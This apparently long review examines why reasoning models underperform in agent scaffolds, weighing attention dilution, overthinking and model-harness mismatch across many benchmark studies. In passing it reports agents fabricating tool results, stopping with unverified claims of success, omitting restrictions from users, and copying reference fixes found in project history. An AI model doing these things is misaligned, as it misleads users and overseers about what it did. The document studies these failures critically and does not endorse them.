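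On GSM8K, which has easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% both when given one question per query and when given 3 to 12. The solutions are shorter there, but the result shows that having earlier reasoning in the context is not enough to lower accuracy.

*REST* also allows a rough comparison between reasoning models and ordinary ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83.4% to 42.5% when given several problems at once. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, fell only from 73.0% to 53.9%. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled reasoning model lost less than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, falling from 94.6% to 89.0% while the ordinary model fell from 82.2% to 73.4%. If long traces diluted attention in every reasoning model, the larger one should also have lost more than its ordinary counterpart.

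### Length without distraction

Length can lower accuracy even when the extra text contains nothing to confuse the model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when blank space replaced the essays, though usually by less.

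Du and colleagues then blocked all attention to the filler. This restores $n$ in the softmax formula to its original value, so accuracy should have recovered if competition for attention were the whole problem. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's score on GSM8K was still 19.6 points below its baseline of 86.1%, and its score on HumanEval, a coding test, was 50 points below its baseline of 57.3%. The only remaining difference from the baseline was the distance between the facts and the question. They link the loss to a bias, learned in training, about where in a context the relevant text lies. Some of what people call attention dilution may therefore be unfamiliarity with long distances, which more training on long contexts could reduce.

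Commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added up variables perfectly across 30,000 blank tokens, although GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K. All of these models are now old, and the two small models with the largest losses had not been trained to reason.

The study by Bansal and colleagues is more relevant to reasoning models because it varied both the length of the context and the use of thinking. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters had to find either a one-line bug in 5 to 10,000 lines of code or the single faulty entry in a log of 25 to 500 bank transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the context grew. Thinking helped on short inputs, but its advantage shrank with length until the models scored about the same with or without it.

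If a long context replaces the scaffold in the four-cell comparison, this is a negative interaction in which thinking doesn't lower accuracy. Someone who runs an agent with a long context might be wasting money on thinking, but turning it off wouldn't improve accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also prove a limit that helps explain the pattern. In a single attention layer, the share of a buried fact's signal that a thinking token carries can't exceed the attention weight the token gives that fact. A long trace therefore can't recover the fact unless some token in the trace first attends strongly to it.

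### Distractors and spurious features

The formula treats all competing text alike, but some irrelevant text is much more harmful than the rest. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The simplest prompt contains the statement "you have an apple and an orange", then one to five irrelevant probability statements or Python snippets, then a question about how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always 2.

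With little or no reasoning, the models almost always got the probability version right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on that version and to about 80% on the version with Python snippets. In its traces, it considers the simple answer and then goes back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable on the probability version, and its accuracy on the Python version rose with larger reasoning budgets.

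Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning both by requesting a larger or smaller budget and by sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers, but it showed no such fall when they requested longer reasoning. The ranked comparison is weaker evidence because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the error would explain the length. The results for Claude Opus 4 are more convincing because they appear under both methods.

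In the regression task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours are the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Including eight or sixteen worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. If length alone were the problem, the examples would have made the predictions worse, because they made the context longer.

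In another variant, Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes, and models often applied the complicated solution they had learned for the real paradox. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, apparently by making the resemblance less obvious. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did no noticeable harm. The study therefore shows that long reasoning can increase the effect of a misleading cue, and that this varies by model and task.

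In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of irrelevant and misleading text more systematically. They gave seven reasoning models tasks from 11 datasets, either clean or with one of three additions: a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a misleading passage written for that question. On questions that require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% with clean prompts, 81.0% with random documents and 33.0% with misleading passages. The more a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning.

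The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is so large partly because Lee and colleagues averaged the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply. For the model with the 80% drop, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the ordinary average falls by about 45%.

Models from 2026 still vary in how well they resist distraction. In *No More, No Less* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, working as a command-line agent, resisted 88% of planted distractors that were unrelated to the task, but only 50% of those written to fit it. Golikov and colleagues distorted the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, some of which mixed in a second problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 3% and 8% of their accuracy, while the smaller Nemotron model lost 53% and Qwen3 lost 47%. These tests don't repeat the counting and regression tasks, but they suggest that the strongest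 models now handle irrelevant text far better than the open models do, and that text that looks relevant can still mislead at least some agents.

### Attention to instructions

Scaffolds usually contain instructions about format, length or permitted actions, and long reasoning might cause a model to neglect them. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on instructions such as "write at least 400 words", with and without a prompt to reason first. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints a program can check, Llama-3-8B satisfied 75.2% of the constraints when it answered directly and 59.0% when it reasoned first. Models often planned the content well but missed a word limit or added a helpful remark that broke a rule.

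Reasoning lowered scores much less in models trained to do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% with thinking off and 90.2% with it on. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. The large losses come from models that Li and colleagues prompted to reason, so they are weak evidence about models trained to reason.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average attention to the words of the constraints while it wrote its answer. Attention was usually lower after reasoning. Part of the drop is expected, because any text inserted before the answer takes some of the attention. But attention fell further when reasoning led the model to break a constraint than when it helped. The length of the reasoning, however, had no meaningful correlation with how well models followed instructions. If dilution were the main cause,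 longer reasoning should have done more damage.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite pattern. On mathematics tasks with added constraints, seven models attended more to the constraints in their failed answers than in their successful ones. The two findings may be compatible, because Li and colleagues measured whether models obeyed the constraints, while the later study looked at failures to solve the task. Attention to a constraint could help a model obey it but make the model worse at solving the task. But if both high and low attention can accompany failure, attention weights alone aren't enough to diagnose dilution.

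### Thinking and retrieval in clinical notes

Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, is one of the few to report all four cells. Three models turned 326 conversations between doctors and patients into structured medical notes, with thinking on and off, and with and without retrieval. Retrieval here means adding one example from the same dataset as a guide to style and structure. The scores average seven measures of how closely a note resembles a reference note, with the three datasets weighted equally:

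| Model | Neither | Retrieval only | Thinking only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.454 | 0.484 | +0.018 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.512 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.506 | −0.007 |

GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower with thinking on, both with and without retrieval. For the other two models, the differences were small and the confidence intervals overlap. Retrieval lengthened the context but raised the score in every comparison, with thinking on or off. It helped GPT-5.4 more with thinking on (0.030) than with thinking off (0.012). Two language models also graded the notes from 1 to 5, and retrieval reduced the drop from thinking in both sets of grades, from 0.82 to 0.49 points in one and from 1.08 to 0.66 in the other.

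The positive interaction is based on little data. One of the three datasets has only ten test consultations but counts for a third of the score, and it accounts for about 0.013 of GPT-5.4's 0.018. It is safer to conclude that the study found no sign that thinking and retrieval interfere with each other. Faisal suggests that writing medical notes depends more on faithful compression than on open-ended deliberation, which would explain why thinking hurts with or without the extra text. One example note is also a very light scaffold, with no tool calls or later steps in which reasoning traces could accumulate.

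### Length or combination?

The main objection to the dilution view is that most of its evidence shows harm from length or misleading text rather than from combining reasoning with a scaffold. Du and colleagues lengthened the context without a trained reasoning trace or a scaffold, and Golikov and colleagues used reasoning models but no scaffold. Thinking can also do harm without a long input. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer, turning thinking on significantly lowered the rate of correct refusals in 8 of 13 models given no retrieved text, and significantly raised it in none.

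Lee and colleagues put reasoning models into a real scaffold, an agent loop with tools such as retrievers and calculators. The loop consistently did better than the plain reasoning model when inputs were clean, but worse when they contained distractors. This is direct evidence that a scaffold can hurt a reasoning model when the context is noisy. But they didn't run the loop with thinking off, and the distractors might have hurt an ordinary model just as much. They also suggest causes other than diluted attention. In their account, the agent relied too heavily on tool output, carried mistaken partial conclusions into later steps, and called tools again on the basis of contaminated text. Such errors could build up even if attention weren't diluted at all.

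A scaffold can also shorten the context, so dilution isn't an argument against scaffolds in general. Golikov and colleagues recommend resetting the context between subtasks, for example by giving each one to a separate agent. Du and colleagues tested a simple version with two calls, in which the model first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem from that copy, without the long text. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the GSM8K accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small non-reasoning model, from 35.5% to 66.7%.

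## The view that reasoning models think when they should act

On the overthinking view, a reasoning model does badly in a scaffold because, when it should call a tool or ask the user a question, it predicts the response in its trace instead. Attention dilution is a separate explanation, which concerns what the model reads.

A coding agent that has just edited a file can run the tests or reason about whether they would pass. Reasoning is enough for a math problem because the question contains everything the model needs, but in a tool loop the missing fact often lies outside the context, and reasoning can't supply it. Wrong guesses also compound. If each predicted result is right 90% of the time, a chain of five is entirely right 59% of the time and a chain of ten only 35%. A model that waits for each actual result can discover its first mistake before building on it. In the extreme case, tool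 calls fall to zero during training and the model relies entirely on guesses.

### The overthinking score

The view comes from *The Danger of Overthinking*, in which Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 4,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Each model worked in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold with tools for running commands and editing files.

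Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run, without learning whether the fix had worked, and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3 mean that the model consistently waited for results, and scores from 8 mean that it relied entirely on its own reasoning. The grading prompt describes three patterns:

- Analysis paralysis: the model keeps planning and makes little progress.
- Rogue actions: after an error, the model issues several actions at once without waiting for the result of the first.
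- Premature disengagement: the model ends the task without checking, because it predicts either that the fix works or that the problem is beyond it.

Four experts also scored 20 runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

Despite its name, the score is a poor measure of how much a model thinks. It is closer to a measure of acting without evidence. Because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning trace, Cuadron and colleagues focused on observable behavior. According to the prompt, a model that repeatedly applies the same failed fix should score 0 because it waits for the result each time, while a model that announces "This fixes it!" and stops should score 10, however briefly it thought.

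Models with higher average scores resolved fewer issues. Each extra point was associated with a drop in the share of issues resolved of about 8 percentage points among reasoning models and 16 among ordinary ones. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and ordinary models 2.2. The paper describes this gap as nearly threefold, but the ratio of its averages is about 1.6.

This comparison mixes strong and weak models. Smaller models had higher scores, but they would fix fewer bugs whatever their scores. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models also disappears in two closely matched pairs. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 2.28, against 2.31 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B.

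The name fits the results for o1 even less well, because o1 had a higher average overthinking score at low reasoning effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43). It also resolved fewer issues at low effort, 21.0% compared with 29.1%.

The best evidence for the score comes from using it to choose between runs. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the run with the lower score, the success rate rose from 21.0% to 27.3%. The two runs cost $800, compared with $1,400 for one at high effort. With three runs, the rate reached 30.3%. Task difficulty can't explain these gains, because the choice is always between runs of the same model on the same task. These gains show that a run without proper checks is more likely to have failed, but not that long thinking caused the missing checks.

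The score may also depend partly on the scaffold's format. When o1 at high effort could request tools through its native function-calling format instead of plain text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its average score fell from 2.43 to 1.05.

All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier. Since then, developers have trained models to reason between tool calls, and newer studies have directly varied the amount of thinking.

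### Invented tool results

Zhou, Tie and colleagues describe a similar failure in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025). They used their evaluation framework, LaRMA, to compare three ordinary models with five reasoning models on nine kinds of agent task. They report that the reasoning models often wrote out their present and future actions with imagined results, instead of waiting for real ones.

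DeepSeek-R1 generated correct plans in 93.6% of cases, compared with 60.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20.0% for GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.2% at calling a tool with the right parameters, while GPT-4o scored 89.2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's low score to a tendency to fabricate data when no real-time result was available.

A fixed problem with the format of the tool requests seems at least as likely an explanation as overthinking. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 both scored exactly 16.22%, and neither improved after up to five rounds of feedback. A fixed problem would produce that pattern more readily than a varying tendency to overthink. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, scored 86.5%, so reasoning alone does not explain the failure.

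Zhou and colleagues also removed the written "thought" from the ReAct loop, so that each step required only an action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on all three tasks, by 5 points on household tasks and 13 on both web shopping and question answering. DeepSeek-R1 got worse on all three, by 4 to 7 points. Each task had only 55 examples, so 13 points is seven examples. The models still reasoned internally, so the experiment tested the effect of an extra thinking step in the scaffold.

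If reasoning models plan well but act badly, a team should do better with an ordinary model acting and a reasoning model reviewing its attempts. Zhou and colleagues recommend this division of labor, and in their early study such mixed teams beat teams of ordinary models on planning tasks. But DeepSeek-R1 did as well as the mixed teams or better when it filled both roles, scoring 100% on plan generation compared with 90.9% for the best mixed team.

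### Agents that tell users less

The user may also have the missing information, or may need information from the agent. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether mandatory thinking disrupts this exchange. The agents helped simulated users with 115 retail tasks, 50 airline bookings and 224 phone-assistant tasks.

In the main experiment, the prompt required six models to call a "think" function before every reply or tool call. On the retail tasks, all six did worse:

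| Model | Retail success without the think call | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | 53.9% |

The paper lists Gemini's loss as 37 points, but the two scores it gives for Gemini differ by 30.4. The other models' losses are each small enough to be noise, but all six models did worse, which suggests a real effect. On the airline tasks, five of the six did worse and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by about 4 points. On the phone tasks, all six did worse, but four of them by less than 0.6 points.

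One retail case illustrates the proposed cause. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the shop could cancel only the whole order. Without the think call, the agent explained this and the customer kept the order. With it, the agent never mentioned the restriction, and the customer approved a cancellation that failed the task.

Li and colleagues measured how common such omissions were by having GPT-4.1 split the agents' replies into single statements and count those that gave the user information. The count fell in nearly all models. In a human check of 20 DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the count also fell, but by less, from 47.1 to 37.8 statements per run, compared with 47.8 to 32.5 in GPT-4.1's count.

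Writing less probably doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most accuracy. Its replies of at least 150 tokens fell only from 0.42 to 0.34 per task, a change that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's fell from 0.64 to 0.12, yet it lost far less accuracy.

The form of the thinking step also matters. Li and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of tasks, asking for a written thought before each action, as in ReAct. Success rose in seven comparisons, fell in five and did not change in two. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the same trend persists under this format. The losses were consistent only when the thinking step was a compulsory function call, which is part of the scaffold. Those losses also appear in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models.

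As a remedy, Li and colleagues added an instruction to interact actively and disclose as much information as possible. Success on the retail tasks rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points in the three models tested. On the airline tasks, one model did not change and the other two gained 2 and 4 points, which amounts to one and two more tasks. The result suggests that telling users more helps agents in general. But the agents in this test were not required to make a think call. Nobody has tested the instruction on agents that were, so it is unknown whether it would reverse the harm from mandatory thinking.

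### Thinking and precise movement

In robotics-style tasks, thinking seems to help with some skills and hurt others. Peng, Bu and colleagues (*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, 2026) placed image-reading models in simulated rooms. At each step, the model saw the view from its position and chose a movement, such as turning 15 degrees or moving forward half a meter.

With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 became better at describing what they saw and planning multi-step tasks, but worse at navigating to an object and at alignment, which means turning the view until a crosshair sits on the target. Peng and colleagues suggest that excessive reasoning interferes with the "intuitive execution of basic actions".

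The comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same models on the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain the difference. The suggested cause is a guess, however, and other results in the study fit poorly with it. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had the highest success rates of all 15 models on both alignment (64.2%) and navigation (63.2%), while GPT-4o's rate on alignment was 7.5%. These two models differ in more than reasoning, but o3's results show that a model trained to reason need not be poor at precise movement.

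### Hard tasks and long thinking

A correlation between longer reasoning and failure is hard to interpret because task difficulty can cause both. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning on easy tasks and solves 90% of them, and writes 10,000 tokens on hard tasks and solves 30%. Longer reasoning then correlates with failure, but if the model would have solved only 10% of the hard tasks with short reasoning, the extra reasoning tripled its success rate on them.

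Labeling runs as "over-reasoning" doesn't solve this problem. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge whether small models reasoned too much, too little or adequately. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, it labeled 89.4% of Phi-4-reasoning's runs as over-reasoning, although that model had the highest accuracy, 92.4%. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, the two reasoning models solved only about 12%, and every run labeled as under-reasoning ended in a wrong or incomplete answer. A limit of 4,096 output tokens cut off Phi-4-reasoning on 164 of the 165 tasks, so many of the answers may have been unfinished. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the three models tested, made the tool calls for all three, so the other two, including Phi-4-reasoning, never had to choose between thinking and acting.

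An experimenter can separate the effect of thinking from that of task difficulty by varying the amount of thinking on the same set of tasks. If thinking does harm by replacing action, more thinking should lower both the number of actions and the success rate.

### Turning thinking up and down

In an early test of this kind, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared four pairs of settings, such as Claude Opus 4.1 with and without reasoning, across several benchmarks and scaffolds. It reports that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. That is close to what chance would give, so it is weak evidence of harm and little evidence of benefit.

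Newer models mostly gain from thinking. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied reasoning effort in eight models within fixed agent scaffolds. Seven of the models allowed thinking to be turned off. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line, these seven solved the following shares:

| Model | Thinking off | Lowest effort | Highest effort tested |
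|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 75.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | 69.7% |

Five of the seven did better at the highest effort than with thinking off. Only Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, did worse, by five tasks. But three models lost 9 to 18 points when thinking went from off to the lowest effort, which doesn't fit a simple account in which thinking becomes harmful in large amounts. Claude Sonnet 5 also lost 7 points between the same two settings on competition mathematics, where it had no tools, so the scaffold can't be the whole cause.

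Sun and colleagues also tested coding agents on 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In the original version, agents could find the correct fix in the project's history, and GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest. Any improvement from higher effort in that version may therefore come partly from copying. After Sun and colleagues removed the history, five of the seven models still did better at the highest effort than with thinking off. Claude Sonnet 5's score did not change, and GLM-5.2 solved three fewer tasks.

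GPT-5.6-sol also acted more when it thought more. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that it solved at every effort setting, it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at its highest. Much of the extra work was checking, which is nearly the opposite of premature disengagement. On the corrected coding tasks, all eight models took more verification steps at the highest effort than at the lowest, whether they succeeded or failed.

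Thinking can replace actions, and this may do no harm. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort. Elsewhere, adding thinking to a planner has reduced tool calls and raised accuracy. Counting actions is therefore not enough to diagnose overthinking, because an experimenter also has to know whether the skipped actions would have returned something the model needed.

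Two other studies also found that current agents do better with more effort. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organization, raising effort from low to the highest setting increased pass rates by 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents took up to 3.8 times as many turns at higher effort, and the models whose reasoning grew most improved most. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of its five-task episodes at low effort and all of them at high effort, with fewer failed searches. Each figure comes from only 20 episodes, but the difference is large.

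### Choosing effort at each step

An agent may not need much thinking to open a web page, even if thinking helps on average. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose low, medium or high reasoning effort before each step of a larger agent, gpt-oss-20b. To create training examples from successful runs, they tried every step three times at each effort level. They labeled each step with the lowest level that reproduced the right action all three times.

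They first measured the agent at fixed effort:

| Task | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 35.0% | 47.3% | 54.8% |
| Airline | 32.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% |
| Research questions | 8.0% | 34.0% | 42.7% |
| Websites | 37.4% | 42.6% | 45.0% |

On the research questions, the average number of steps rose from 4.6 at low effort to 55.4 at high effort. The agent stopped searching early at low effort, and more thinking made it search for longer. Yang and colleagues interpret the airline result as a sign of overthinking, but the drop from medium to high effort is two tasks out of 50.

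The retail and airline tasks come from the same benchmark that Li and colleagues used. On the retail tasks, raising gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning effort increased its success by almost 20 points, whereas requiring gpt-oss-120b to make a think call lowered its success by 6 points. The models differ in size, but the contrast suggests that results from forced thinking steps don't carry over to reasoning that a model learned in training.

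Choosing effort at each step mainly saved tokens. The first version of the ARES router matched high effort on the retail tasks with 35% fewer reasoning tokens. On the research questions it used 42% fewer and scored 1.4 points lower, and on the website tasks it used 45% fewer and scored 1.5 points higher. Further training with reinforcement learning raised retail success to 58.5%, about four tasks more than high effort, with 53% fewer reasoning tokens. If thinking at easy steps had seriously hurt accuracy, removing it should have helped more, so most of that thinking seems to have been wasteful rather than harmful.

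*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) presents RACE, a method that trains the agent itself to choose when to reason. RACE looks for steps where earlier reasoning already supports the next action. It removes the reasoning at a step and measures how much less likely the model becomes to produce the reference action. If the likelihood barely falls, RACE treats that reasoning as unnecessary and trains the model to skip it. On four agent benchmarks, this substantially reduced reasoning while performance held steady or improved.

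Sun and colleagues tried a simpler policy that changes effort between attempts. The agent starts at its lowest effort and tries again at the highest only if an outside check finds that it failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut costs by 17.4% compared with always using the highest effort. The policy has a built-in advantage because it gives the agent a second attempt and uses an outside check to detect failure. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

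## The view that model and scaffold are badly matched

The mismatch view holds that a reasoning model loses accuracy in a scaffold either because its training didn't prepare it to work in one or because the scaffold discards information it needs, usually its own earlier reasoning. Developers can fix the first problem with training and the second by changing the scaffold. The view therefore predicts that the losses will disappear after these fixes, whereas they should persist if internal reasoning inherently conflicts with external structure.

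### Ceiling and mismatch

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) makes this idea more precise by splitting an agent's performance into two parts. The ceiling $C_h$ is the best result that any model could achieve through harness $h$. The mismatch $M$ is how far the current model $\pi$ falls short of it:

$$J(\pi, h) = C_h - M(\pi, h)$$

Training a model in a fixed harness changes only $M$, but switching harnesses can change both terms. If a model scores lower in a new harness, an experimenter can't tell from the score alone whether the harness offers less or the model uses it badly.

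Suppose the old harness has a ceiling of 70 and a mismatch of 10, so the model scores 60. A new harness has a ceiling of 85, but the model is unused to it and the mismatch is 35, so the model scores 50. The new harness looks worse, but if training brings the mismatch below 25, the model will score more than 60 in it. In general, the model scores higher in the new harness $h'$ than in the old harness $h$ once the mismatch in $h'$ is less than $M(\pi, h) + C_{h'} - C_h$.

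The paper tested this on MiniWoB++, a set of small tasks on web pages, with a harness that let the agent send clicks in batches. After training with batched clicks, the model did better than one that had continued training in the original harness, so the extra training alone can't explain the gain.

### Reasoning models that stop calling tools

Many early reasoning models learned to reason on problems they had to solve without tools. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave one such model, the small Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a tool for running code and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model was accurate from the start but hardly ever called the tool, and its average number of calls fell to zero during training.

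This is surprising because the model gave up tool calls that would have increased its reward. A correct answer earned $1 + 0.1n$, where $n$ is the number of tool calls, up to a cap. One possible reason is that the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If few attempts contain a tool call, and those few tend to go wrong, the model rarely receives the bonus and training does little to reinforce tool calls. Yu and colleagues also penalized responses that came close to the length limit, which may have discouraged a model with long traces from adding tool calls.

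These models reportedly do call search tools when a question requires knowledge they lack, so they seem to avoid tools only on problems they have learned to solve by reasoning alone. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model that can solve an equation unaided doesn't need a program to do it. But training can't teach a model to use a tool it never calls.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning model on about 3,000 complete examples of problem-solving with tools before the reinforcement learning. The model then used the tool actively again, kept its long reasoning and did much better than the version without this fine-tuning.

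Yu and colleagues also compared the reasoning model with an instruction model, meaning one trained to follow instructions without long internal reasoning. They report this comparison inconsistently. In the results they describe the two models as reaching comparable accuracy, but in the analysis they call the instruction model superior and recommend starting from one. They propose that the reasoning model has to unlearn old habits while it acquires new ones, which is a version of the conflict view, but they didn't test this. If the two models really did reach comparable accuracy, fine-tuning removed the reasoning model's disadvantage, as the mismatch view predicts, but its early lead disappeared as well.

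The instruction model was also badly matched to the tool loop. The table gives its scores without tools and in that loop before any training there, along with the scores of DemyAgent-4B, the agent Yu and colleagues trained from it. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Benchmark | No tools | Tool loop, before training | Tool loop, after training |
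|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 17.9% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 47.4% | 16.3% | 70.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52.0% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.1% | 23.0% | 26.8% |

Before training, the tool loop lowered this model's AIME 2024 score by 45 points. The model has no thinking mode, but an experimenter who found such a loss after testing only a reasoning model might have blamed its reasoning. After training, the agent in the loop outscored the original model without tools on three of the four benchmarks.

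Training may have improved the model's mathematics as well as its use of tools, so some of the rise from 17.9% to 72.6% could have nothing to do with the match between model and scaffold. Yu and colleagues don't report DemyAgent-4B's scores without tools, so the size of this effect is unknown. On LiveCodeBench, the trained agent still scored 8 points below the 35.1% that the original model scored without tools. This counts against the view, because an agent can always ignore a tool that doesn't help. However, Yu and colleagues apparently took the 35.1% from another source, so the test conditions may have differed.

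The kind of training example also mattered. One set of examples came from written solutions in which tool calls had replaced some of the reasoning steps. The instruction model scored 4.4% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on these stitched examples, which was worse than with no fine-tuning, and 33.2% after fine-tuning on complete, real tool-using runs. Yu and colleagues argue that stitched examples teach a model how to call a tool but not when or why.

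### Transfer between harnesses

A model that has learned to use tools in one harness may still fail in another. *Orchard* (2026), a project for training open-source agents, used two harnesses, OpenHands and the simpler mini-swe-agent, to test coding models in the one they were trained in and in the other. The models resolved 53.5% to 57.9% of software issues in the familiar harness and 19.0% to 28.0% in the unfamiliar one. *Orchard* attributes the drop to the models having learned how one harness formats tool calls, lays out results and handles turn-taking, instead of general engineering skill.

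Planning may be another habit that models pick up from a harness. Thangarajah (2026), in *DCAS*, built a layer that connects any command-line coding harness to any model, then varied where the agent's plan came from. Better plans raised performance more than switching harnesses lowered it. Fine-tuning a model on a small set of well-planned runs from one harness also improved its performance in harnesses it hadn't trained on. *Orchard* concludes that training in a single harness can't produce an agent that works well across harnesses. The findings are compatible, since a model can improve in an unfamiliar harness and still do better in the familiar one.

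Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separated knowledge of a task from skill with a harness. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on successful runs by the larger Qwen3-32B. To teach the harness alone, they used what they call harness rehearsal, rewriting each task so that the instructions contained the solution. The model might be told, for instance, to list the files in a folder, take the first name that doesn't begin with a dot, and create a new file using that name. It didn't have to work out the solution but still had to carry out each step through the harness.

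On a benchmark of multi-step function calls, training on solved tasks from other harnesses gave a score of 8.5% in the target harness. Rehearsal in the target harness alone gave 32.5%, and combining the two gave 58.8%. The model could therefore have learned much of what a task required and still failed because it couldn't express this through the harness. This is the best evidence of such a mismatch, because the rehearsal examples gave away the solution, so the model could learn little from them except how to use the harness.

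Sometimes a model fails because it submits nothing. In *CoTrace* (2026), a supervised fine-tuned model resolved 24.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with mini-swe-agent and 35.0% with a harness developed alongside the model. Runs that ended without a proposed fix fell from 155 to 64. Before fine-tuning, the model had resolved 34.7% with mini-swe-agent, so fine-tuning had made it worse in that harness.

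Reinforcement learning seems to cause less of this damage. The *CoTrace* model trained with it scored 36.7% with mini-swe-agent, slightly above the original. Lee and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning in one harness could reduce performance in another to near zero, while reinforcement learning in one harness did not substantially harm performance in the others. This may be because their fine-tuning trained the model to predict every token of a run, including the harness's messages, while their reinforcement learning trained it only on the tokens it wrote.

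Training also tends to help more when the model is less familiar with the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a system called Polar, which used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model inside several existing harnesses. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made for it, and 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex.

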